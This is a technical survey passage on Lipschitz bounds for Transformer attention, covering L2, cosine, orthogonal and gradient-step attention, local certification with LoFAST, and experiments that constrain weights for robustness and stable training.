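In exchange, L2 attention is more limited in what it can compute. A token can't give another token more weight than it gives itself, so no other token can receive more than half of its weight. An ordinary attention head can put nearly all its weight on one other token, for instance to copy the previous word.

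Making the layer 1-Lipschitz also requires dividing it by its bound. For one head with k = 64, 1,024 tokens and matrices of norm 1, the bound is 75. If all the tokens shift by the same vector, the distances between them and the attention weights stay the same. The output then moves by at most 1/8 of the shift before the division and at most 1/600 after it.

Kim and colleagues wanted the bound for invertible networks, because x + f(x) is invertible whenever f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Gupta and Verma (2023) instead use L2 attention for certification in *CertViT*. They train some vision Transformers with it from scratch and convert others from pretrained dot-product attention. They report that simply forcing the Lipschitz constant down makes these networks hard to train and leaves clean and certified accuracy very low.

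### Scaled cosine attention

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, keep the inner product but limit the length of the vectors that enter it. They divide each query, key and value u by √(‖u‖² + ε), so none is longer than 1, and compute

ν softmax(τQKᵀ)V.

The numbers ν and τ are fixed or trainable. Every score lies between −τ and τ, however long the tokens are.

By using the constant 1/2 for softmax, Nair removed a factor of 2 from the original analysis. The tightened bound is

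(ν/√ε) (n²τ‖W_K‖ + nτ‖W_Q‖ + 2n‖W_V‖).

With 196 tokens, ν = 1, τ = 10, ε = 0.00001 and matrices of norm 1, it comes to about 122 million. Most of this comes from the factor n², which is avoidable. Consider the normalised queries, keys and values separately:

- Moving the values by a Frobenius distance of 1, with the weights fixed, moves the output by at most √n.
- Moving query i changes only row i, and by at most τ times as much, because the vectors in the average have length at most 1. The queries together contribute at most τ.
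- Moving a key can change all n rows, so the keys contribute at most τ√n.

Each normalisation has a gain of at most 1/√ε, so the layer's constant is at most

(ν/√ε) (τ‖W_Q‖ + √n τ‖W_K‖ + √n‖W_V‖).

The same settings then give about 52,000. The table compares the bounds for one head with k = 64 and matrices of norm 1. The first row uses the theorem of Castin and colleagues as printed.

| Attention | 196 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
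|---|---|---|
| Dot-product, tokens of length up to 10 | 607 | 1,390 |
| L2 | 24 | 75 |
| Scaled cosine, Nair's bound | 122 million | 3.3 billion |
| Scaled cosine, bound with √n | 52,000 | 114,000 |

The cosine bound is still large mainly because the normalisation has a peak gain of 1/√ε, which is 316 here. For 196 tokens, raising ε to 1 lowers the bound to 164, but short vectors then stay short, as with RMSNorm, and their scores stay close to zero.

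Such bounds are far too large for certification, but Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer for stable training and enforce its Lipschitz bound only at initialisation. They combine cosine attention with CenterNorm, weighted residual sums and initial weights scaled by their spectral norm. A small LipsFormer based on the Swin Transformer reached 82.7% accuracy on clean ImageNet images after 300 epochs, without the usual warm-up phase in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. One based on the CSwin Transformer reached 83.5%.

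### Orthogonal attention for text

In *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) design attention for certification from the start. They make every linear map in the attention layer orthogonal. Because this alone does not guarantee the bound, they also bound the Lipschitz constant of each softmax output and combine these constants in a weighted sum.

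They tested three-layer Transformers on Yelp and SST, two collections of reviews labelled by sentiment. The table gives certified radii in word-embedding space for their method and the best earlier one. For QQP, a set of question pairs, they placed their Transformer on top of a pretrained BERT and certified it against changes in BERT's embeddings.

| Dataset | Earlier certificate | Orthogonal attention |
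|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.061 | 1.733 |
| SST | 0.110 | 0.979 |
| QQP, on BERT embeddings | 0.071 | 0.368 |

The improvement on Yelp is about 28-fold. A radius of 1.733 covers the substitution of any twelve words if each new embedding is 0.5 from the old one, but does not cover even one substitution if the distance is 2.

### Attention as a gradient step

The convex potential layer is 1-Lipschitz because it takes a short enough gradient step on a convex function. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb apply the same idea to attention in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*. Their layer updates a query token x, given context tokens yⱼ, by

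x − η Σⱼ pⱼAyⱼ, with weights pⱼ proportional to exp(xᵀAyⱼ).

This is attention with a minus sign in which one matrix A produces both the scores and the values. The sum is the gradient of a convex function of x, the logarithm of the average of exp(xᵀAyⱼ). The second derivative of this function is the covariance C of the vectors Ayⱼ under the weights. If none of these vectors is longer than B, the eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and B². The derivative of the layer is I − ηC, so its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 as long as

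η ≤ 2/B².

The layer is then 1-Lipschitz in x for any number of context tokens.

The step size limits how far the layer can move a token, and the limit tightens as attention gets sharper. The sum has length at most B, so the layer moves a token by at most 2/B. For tokens of length up to R, scores are at most RB, so they can reach S only if B is at least S/R. No token can then move farther than 2R/S. With R = 10 and S = 10, for example, a token can move by at most 2.

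In self-attention, the tokens are both queries and context, but the Lipschitz constant of 1 does not cover changes in the context. For example, let the tokens be numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, with A = 1 and the largest allowed step, η = 8. Moving every token from 0 to 0.1 then moves every output from 0 to 0.1 − 8 × 0.1 = −0.7, which is seven times as far.

Furuya and colleagues prove that the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the context, where changes in the context are measured by the average distance its tokens have to move. This constant depends on the domain, and they give no value for it. They also prove that deep networks of such layers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C. The theorem does not cover classifiers that output several scores. They note another obstacle to practical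 certificates: B depends on the inputs each layer can receive and is hard to estimate in a deep network.

They also cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which uses proximal maps instead of explicit gradient steps. A proximal map of a convex function is 1-Lipschitz for any step size, so η needs no upper limit.

### Removing the sequence length

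*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) removes the factor √n from the value path by using the doubly stochastic attention of the Sinkformer, an earlier architecture. The rows and columns of the attention matrix P all sum to 1, so P has a spectral norm of at most 1, like the mixing matrices in hyper-connections. The value path therefore has a gain of at most ‖W_V‖ for any number of tokens.

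The attention scores still contribute to the Lipschitz constant because P depends on the tokens. Pethick bounds this contribution by constraining the weights and normalising the input to attention. Doubly stochastic attention weights therefore remove one source of length dependence but do not make attention 1-Lipschitz by themselves.

Doubly stochastic attention matrices also restrict what attention can do. The total weight that each token receives is exactly 1, so the tokens cannot all focus on the same word. The restriction is most severe in language models with a causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. The first token can then attend only to itself, so the first row of the matrix is (1, 0, …, 0). This entry already brings the first column's sum to 1, so no later token can attend to the first one. Repeating the argument for each column leaves only the identity matrix,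 in which no token attends to any other. Doubly stochastic attention is therefore usable only without a causal mask, or with column sums that are not exactly 1.

The bound matters because a recurrent-depth model applies the same block to its state many times. If each step averages the block's output equally with the encoded query, a Lipschitz constant below 2 for the block ensures that the step brings any two states closer together. Pethick shows that the error from backpropagating through only the last few steps then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps included.

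Like attention, the SwiGLU feed-forward block common in recent language models needs a normalised input to have a Lipschitz bound. It multiplies two functions of the same token, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. Pethick bounds it by limiting both the spectral norm and the length of each row in the matrices that produce the two factors.

### Bounding ordinary attention near one input

Certification doesn't require a constant for all inputs, or even for every pair of inputs in a ball. It is enough to know how far the output can move from its value at the input X. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, compute such a bound, called LoFAST, without changing attention. For one head and a perturbation of length at most r, the output moves by at most

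ζr + (r/√k) (‖M‖ + r‖W_QW_Kᵀ‖) (‖XW_VW_O‖ + r‖W_VW_O‖).

ζ is the exact gain at X when the attention weights stay fixed, and it includes the residual sum if there is one. This avoids the triangle inequality, which would add the gains of the two branches even where they partly cancel. The other term covers the change in the attention weights, and the matrix M gives the first-order change in the scores. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax, and using the sharper value of 1/2 would halve this term.

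To cover a whole network, one computes the bound for the first attention layer and uses it as r for the next. Any 1-Lipschitz layers in between leave r unchanged.

For a single attention layer with a residual sum, LoFAST is nearly exact. At r = 0.1, its bound was 0.294, while the largest change that Havens and colleagues found by gradient ascent was 0.286. An earlier bound based on a local Lipschitz constant was 197. But even exact bounds for each layer become loose when the layers are stacked, because the worst perturbation for one layer is usually not what the previous layer produces. With a gain of 2.9 per layer, the bound would grow by a factor of about 200 over five layers.

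The table shows certified accuracy (%) on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for small vision Transformers with tokens of width 128. CROWN is a general-purpose verifier that propagates bounds through every operation. A dash marks runs that failed with numerical overflow.

| Layers | Method | r = 0.02 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 0.055 |
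| 3 | CROWN | 41.2 | 14.1 | – | 6.7 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 0.077 |
| 4 | CROWN | 42.9 | – | – | 13.3 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.094 |
| 5 | CROWN | 44.7 | – | – | 20.4 |

CROWN certified more images at the smallest radius but took over 100 times as long, and it ran out of memory at six layers. Each method certified some images that the other missed. Running LoFAST first and CROWN on the remaining images raised certified accuracy at r = 0.05 to 20.0% for a three-layer network. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the combination reached 29.5% at the same radius.

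### Networks that shift features instead

A fixed linear map between positions avoids the problem because its weights do not depend on the input. The simplest such map is a shift, which moves some channels of every token to a neighbouring position. A shift that wraps around at the edges of the image is orthogonal, since it only rearranges numbers, and one that fills the edges with zeros is still 1-Lipschitz.

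LIPSHIFT, the image network with CenterNorm described earlier, replaces attention with shifts. It takes them from ShiftViT, a vision Transformer that made the same replacement and had similar accuracy on ImageNet. Menon and colleagues chose shifts over L2 attention because the L2 bound depends on the input size, which makes it hard to obtain a tight Lipschitz constant for the network. Their training loss uses the network's Lipschitz constant to enlarge the margin between the correct class and every other class.

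LipNeXt uses shifts in 1-Lipschitz networks with up to about a billion parameters. As Brau and colleagues describe it, each mixing layer has the form

x ↦ RᵀS(Rx),

where R is an orthogonal matrix that acts on the channels and S is the shift. Manifold optimisation keeps R orthogonal during training. Both R and S preserve length, so the layer does too.

The matrix R lets the layer choose which combinations of channels to move. For instance, take two channels a and b, and let R turn them into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If S moves only the first of these one position to the right, the new value of a at position p is

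½(a + b) at position p − 1, plus ½(a − b) at position p.

The layer therefore combines neighbouring positions as a small convolution would, but without the difficulty of making a convolution kernel orthogonal.

Unlike attention, a shift connects the same positions for every image, and it moves information a short distance. Crossing a 14 × 14 grid of patches takes 13 single-position shifts, whereas one attention layer connects every pair of patches.

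### How far certified Transformers have come

The CIFAR-10 results support the October 2026 assessment by Brau and colleagues, who knew of no Transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The largest SLL network, in its corrected exponential version, had 64.8% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, or about 0.14, and 20.6% at radius 1. The three-layer Transformer with LoFAST and CROWN reached 20.0% at radius 0.05, one twentieth of that. The Transformers in that test were very small, so part of the gap may come from their size and training.

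A comparison with matched configurations supports the same conclusion. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) replaced every non-Lipschitz operation in Transformers and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several kinds of linear layer. None had higher certified accuracy than LiResNet, the paper's own residual convolutional network. The paper attributes this to its bounds for attention, which were still too loose, although it had tightened the bounds for the feed-forward blocks.

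Gupta and Verma's result may be an exception. They claim better certified accuracy for their converted vision Transformers than for earlier networks trained under Lipschitz constraints. This is hard to reconcile with the matched comparison from the same year, which found no such advantage. Their claim is therefore weak evidence against the assessment until someone compares both kinds of network under the same conditions.

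Xu and colleagues' text results neither support nor contradict it. A radius of 1.733 is larger than the usual radii for images, but it measures distance between word embeddings, not pixels, and no convolutional network has been certified in the same space for comparison.

LIPSHIFT and LipNeXt have no attention, so they do not change the assessment either. LipNeXt shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can have a billion parameters, which suggests that the obstacle is attention rather than network size.

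The assessment applies to deterministic certificates based on Lipschitz bounds. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, needs only the network's outputs, so it works with ordinary attention. Havens and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 that used it to certify Transformers. The guarantees from randomised smoothing hold only with a chosen probability, and each requires running the network many times.

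## Experiments on Transformers with constrained weights

Experiments that constrain a Transformer's weights but keep dot-product attention either add penalties to the training loss or impose strict constraints by correcting every weight matrix after each training step. Strict constraints have produced Transformers with small proved Lipschitz bounds, but roughly halved accuracy on internet text. Papers that use penalties report better accuracy under attack or better translations, but prove little about the Lipschitz constant.

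### Seven ways to limit a weight matrix

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods for correcting the weight matrices after every optimiser step. The last column shows whether each method kept to a preset limit when they trained small networks with the Muon optimiser.

| Method | Effect on the singular values | Kept to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | shrinks all by the same small factor | yes |
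| Spectral weight decay | shrinks only the largest | sets none |
| Spectral normalisation | rescales all so that the largest meets the limit | yes |
| Stiefel projection | moves all towards the limit | yes |
| Spectral hammer | sets the largest to the limit | no |
| Spectral soft cap | lowers those near the limit, barely changes the rest | yes |
| Spectral hard cap | cuts off those above the limit | yes |

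Muon replaces each weight update with a nearly orthogonal matrix times the learning rate η, so no update has a spectral norm above about η. Ordinary weight decay then puts a strict bound on the spectral norm of the weights. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and then adds an update of norm η, their norm can never grow beyond 1/λ, where decay removes as much as the update adds. The more common optimiser AdamW scales every entry of an update separately and gives no such limit. For example, a d × d update whose entries all equal η has spectral norm dη.

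The soft cap, which Newhouse and colleagues designed for Muon, applies two polynomials to the singular values, first x − αx³ and then x + αx³. The two nearly cancel when x is small, so the soft cap mainly lowers large singular values. For example, if the limit is 1, η is 0.01, and an update has just raised the largest singular value to 1.01, the soft cap with α ≈ 0.058 returns it to 1 and lowers a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.4997. Spectral normalisation would lower the 0.5 to 0.495, and a Stiefel projection would raise it towards 1. The polynomials need only matrix products, so the soft cap doesn't require computing the singular values.

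Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 800 small Transformers on Shakespeare text. In both sets, weight decay and spectral normalisation reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. Among the classifiers trained with Muon, spectral normalisation and the two caps came within 1% of plain weight decay's accuracy with smaller Lipschitz bounds. The other methods, including the Stiefel projection, came within 4%.

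That last result is the study's only evidence on orthogonal weights, since the Transformers did not use the Stiefel projection. It suggests that raising small singular values reduces accuracy more than capping large ones. However, the classifiers used ReLU activations, which lose much of the norm that orthogonal matrices preserve, so the methods might rank differently in a network with MaxMin.

### Bounding the Transformer layer by layer

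Newhouse and colleagues gave the whole Transformer a finite Lipschitz bound by making the changes described earlier (no normalisation, weighted residual sums and attention scores divided by k) and also dividing GELU by its largest slope, 1.13, and the attention output by 3.

They measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), and a change to the token matrix by the RMS of the token that changes most. In these units, attention as a function of its queries, keys and values has a constant of at most

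max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the norms are the largest RMS of any value, query and key. If all three are at most 1, the constant is 1. But a change in one token moves its query, key and value together, which can triple the effect, hence the division by 3.

The bound for the network then comes from norm tracking, in two passes:

1. Bound the RMS of the tokens. The embeddings start at 1 or less. An attention branch multiplies this by at most a third of ‖W_V‖‖W_O‖, and a feed-forward branch by at most ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖/1.13. The weighted residual sum averages the result with the old bound.
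2. Bound the sensitivity. Put the token bounds into the attention formula, then multiply the constants of the weighted residual sums.

The printed formula for a feed-forward block's Lipschitz constant includes an unnecessary division by 1.13, since the rescaled GELU already has a constant of 1. Removing the division raises the bound by at most 13% per block.

These bounds use the RMS norm, so comparing them with Euclidean bounds requires multiplying them by √(output size/input size). The CIFAR-10 classifier with a bound of 15.2 maps 3,072 numbers to 10, so its Euclidean bound is only 0.87. For a language model of width 768 with a vocabulary of 50,000, the conversion increases the bound, and an RMS bound of 10 becomes a Euclidean bound of about 80.

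### Shakespeare and internet text

The Shakespeare models predict the next character. A network with three blocks of width 256 and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy and a loss of 1.29 after 2,000 steps. With the feed-forward formula corrected, its bound is still below 2.9. A well-known public baseline with six blocks of width 384 had a loss of 1.47 after 5,000 steps. The best constrained network had a loss of 1.20 and a bound of about 6. So a network with a small proved bound can still predict well on a small task. Whether the constraint helped is less clear, because the baseline used AdamW and may have been poorly tuned.

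For their experiments on internet text, Newhouse and colleagues modified a 145-million-parameter model from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. They set a limit on the RMS norm of each weight matrix.

| Model | Limit | Proved bound | Tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
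| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.81 | 71 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.58 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

A loss of 5.05 is about what a uniform guess among 156 tokens would give, compared with 27 tokens for the baseline. One plausible reason for the higher loss is that dividing attention scores by k and capping weights at 1 keeps attention almost uniform, though Newhouse and colleagues did not test this separately. Even the model that matched the baseline needed four times as much text.

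The bound of 10 is also uncertain, because the code estimated each spectral norm with only two steps of power iteration and the trained norms exceeded their limit by around 10%. A bound computed from the nominal limit would therefore be too small. Correcting the feed-forward formula adds roughly another 7% to the bound.

The clearest benefit of constraining the weights is stability. The constrained models trained without layer normalisation or any of the speedrun's other safeguards, whereas the same architecture without weight limits diverged. For comparison, LipsFormer, which enforces its bound only at initialisation, reached 30.1% in Newhouse and colleagues' implementation, with a final bound of about 10¹³⁰.

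### How a bound of 10²⁶⁴ can accompany stable training

Most of this number comes from the attention formula. If every weight norm equals the limit of 16, the bound on the tokens' RMS can grow 47-fold per block, reaching about 10²⁰ after twelve blocks with 24 residual sums. Each attention branch then has a constant of 65,536 times the square of the current token bound. The product over all blocks is about 10²⁷⁴ before the output head, close to the reported figure. The growing token bound accounts for about 220 of those 274 powers of ten.

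In a batch of 393,000 tokens, however, the largest single activation was 160, so every token's RMS was far below 10²⁰. The first pass of the calculation assumes that every layer lengthens its input as much as its weights allow, which does not happen on real text.

Tighter token bounds would not make the certificate useful. Even if 160 were a proven limit on the RMS for every input, the same calculation would still give about 10¹⁰⁶. The result would remain this large because the calculation assumes that each layer receives exactly the perturbation it amplifies most, and that attention is as steep as its formula permits.

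Training has much weaker requirements. Activations and gradients must stay moderate in size on the model's actual input text, and no single update should change the output too much. Limits on the weights and on Muon's updates help with both.

The activations are weaker evidence of the constraint's effect than they appear in the table. The constrained models use GELU, but the speedrun baseline squares the output of its ReLUs, so an input of 385 produces an activation of about 148,000. Another unconstrained baseline, with 37.4% accuracy, peaked at 1,464. The constraint probably keeps activations smaller, but by a factor closer to 10 than to 900.

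### Early penalties on the weights

Researchers tried penalties on Transformer weights before they tried strict limits. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *On Orthogonality Constraints for Transformers*, added up to three terms to the loss for translation and dialogue models:

- λ‖AᵀA − I‖² for each attention map A;
- λ‖PᵀP − I‖² for the four attention projections, joined in one matrix P;
- the same kind of term for each of the two feed-forward matrices.

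Orthogonality is an odd target for the attention map term. The entries of A are non-negative and each row sums to 1, so A is orthogonal only if it is a permutation matrix, where each token attends to exactly one token and no two attend to the same one. With a causal mask, A can then only be the identity, as is also the case for doubly stochastic attention.

The penalties were far too weak to force the weights to be orthogonal, since λ was at most 0.000001. If all 512 singular values of a matrix were 2, its penalty would be less than 0.005. Zhang and colleagues do not report the singular values of the trained weights, which may have been far from orthogonal.

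They measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. The table shows six of their ten translation tasks, with the penalties added one after another.

| Translation | None | Attention map | + projections | + feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 34.68 | 34.87 | 34.92 | 35.20 |
| Romanian–English | 32.36 | 32.68 | 32.63 | 32.44 |
| English–Vietnamese | 28.43 | 30.16 | 30.51 | 30.42 |
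| English–Indonesian | 47.40 | 48.09 | 48.05 | 48.33 |
| English–Estonian | 14.17 | 14.83 | 15.06 | 14.87 |
| English–Macedonian | 13.96 | 14.74 | 14.70 | 14.62 |

Most of the gain came from the attention-map term. Adding the feed-forward term raised the score in two tasks and lowered it in four, so these results give little support to orthogonal feed-forward layers. On a larger English–German task, all three terms together raised BLEU from 28.4 to 29.6 for the bigger of two models. But the 28.4 comes from the original 2017 Transformer paper, which trained the model for 300,000 steps, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 800,000, so some of that gain may come from longer training.

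To improve robustness, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, penalised the squared spectral norms of W_Q, W_K and W_V in every head of a vision Transformer, estimating each norm with one step of power iteration per update. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained weights on smaller image sets. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) without and with the penalty. PGD-2 is an attack with two gradient steps, and AutoAttack combines several much stronger attacks.

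| Network | Clean | PGD-2 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 93.0 → 96.5 | 31.9 → 52.9 | 9.1 → 10.4 |
| DeiT-S | 92.3 → 95.0 | 30.5 → 52.8 | 16.0 → 17.2 |
| ConViT-S | 93.5 → 95.6 | 38.6 → 57.7 | 22.6 → 21.0 |

The penalty improved clean accuracy for all three networks. Its gain of about 20 points under the weak attack almost disappeared under the strong one, which suggests that the penalty mainly made successful perturbations harder to find in two steps. Results with adversarial training were also mixed. For ViT-B, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 26.1% to 22.8% on CIFAR-100.

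The theory behind the penalty does not resolve the question either. Hu and colleagues bound the local Lipschitz constant of attention by a product that includes N(N + 1) times the squared norm of the whole token matrix, where N is the number of tokens. For 197 tokens of norm 20 and weight norms of 1, the bound is about 6 billion. As printed, the bound is also invalid for tokens with very small norms, because it goes to zero as the token norms and the radius of the neighborhood shrink, while attention at the zero matrix still averages the values and has a gain of ‖W_V‖.

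### Penalties on the sensitivity of attention

Two later methods penalise how strongly attention's output changes with its input. The JaSMin penalty of Yudin and colleagues uses their simple bound on the softmax derivative. This bound is largest, at 0.5, when two tokens each have half the weight. It falls to 0.18 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.01 when 100 tokens have equal weights. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the attention weights either sharper or flatter, but even with flatter weights, the output can still change quickly with the input when the tokens are far apart.

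Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) use interval arithmetic in *ART* to bound every partial derivative of the attention output over a set of inputs, and add the sum of these bounds to the loss. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB film reviews and on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. They tested it against attacks that replaced words or altered characters in 1,000 test examples per dataset.

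| Accuracy (%) | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, ART | QNLI, BERT | QNLI, ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1 | 91.9 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| TextFooler | 10.3 | 85.3 | 5.8 | 64.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.8 | 72.9 | 3.5 | 43.4 |
| TextBugger | 5.3 | 78.3 | 10.9 | 42.3 |

These improvements are very large for a method that added about 1% to the training time per epoch on IMDB, but some details call for caution. The main table gives a clean IMDB accuracy of 91.9%, while a study of the penalty's weight gives clean accuracies above 99% with nearly the same robust accuracy. On images, the comparison networks have exactly the same scores as in Hu and colleagues' tables. However, Hu and colleagues state that their attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255, while Bouri and colleagues state 8/255. If Bouri and colleagues tested their own networks with the larger perturbation, the comparison understates the benefit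 of their method. If not, the attack strength they state is wrong.

Their certified accuracies, such as 93.8% on IMDB at radius 1 in embedding space, are not certificates in the usual sense. The proof requires the classifier's gradient at an unknown point between the original and perturbed inputs, which the experiments approximate. The proof also bounds the change in the predicted class's score, but not how much another class's score can rise. The percentage counts stable predictions whether or not they are correct, so it can exceed the clean accuracy.

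The penalty reduced the summed bounds in one layer of a vision Transformer from 833 to 0.04. A total of 0.04 means that moving the tokens by a distance of 1 moves the head outputs by at most 0.04, which would suggest that attention hardly responds to the image. But the penalty leaves out the output projection W_O. Dividing W_V by 1,000 and multiplying W_O by 1,000 does not change the network's output, but it divides the measured sensitivity by 1,000. The penalty on W_V in *SpecFormer* can be reduced in the same way. Penalizing the product W_VW_O would prevent this, as would a strict limit on every matrix.

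### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the design in which orthogonal or SLL layers surround ordinary dot-product attention. Newhouse and colleagues come closest, but they also changed the attention scaling, normalisation, residual sums and activation. The penalties do not prevent a layer's Lipschitz constant from exceeding 1.

A direct test would train at least four networks that differ only in their constrained layers:

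| Network | Attention projections | Feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|
| Control | ordinary | ordinary |
| Projections only | orthogonal | ordinary |
| Feed-forward only | ordinary | SLL |
| Both | orthogonal | SLL |

All four networks should share the same attention, the same limit on token length before it, and the same weighted residual sum around it. A fifth network with soft-capped weights would show whether orthogonality itself matters or only the limit on the largest singular value. Since an SLL has half the weights of an ordinary feed-forward block, the comparison should be run once with equal computation and once with equal parameters. The library by Boissin and colleagues supplies orthogonal layers and an SLL block placed between two orthogonal layers. The block is convolutional, but with a 1 × 1 kernel it processes each token separately, as a feed-forward block does.

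Small vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 would be enough for a first result, because LoFAST can certify them quickly. The test should measure clean accuracy, certified accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and the range of learning rates at which each network trains. It should also measure the Jacobian norms of the attention branches and of the whole network, to detect any shift of sensitivity into attention. Each design would need several training runs, since differences of a point or two between runs are common.

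The most informative comparison is between the control and the network that uses SLL layers only in its feed-forward parts, at equal clean accuracy. If the SLL network has a smaller overall Jacobian norm and resists AutoAttack better, the partial constraint is useful even without a proof.
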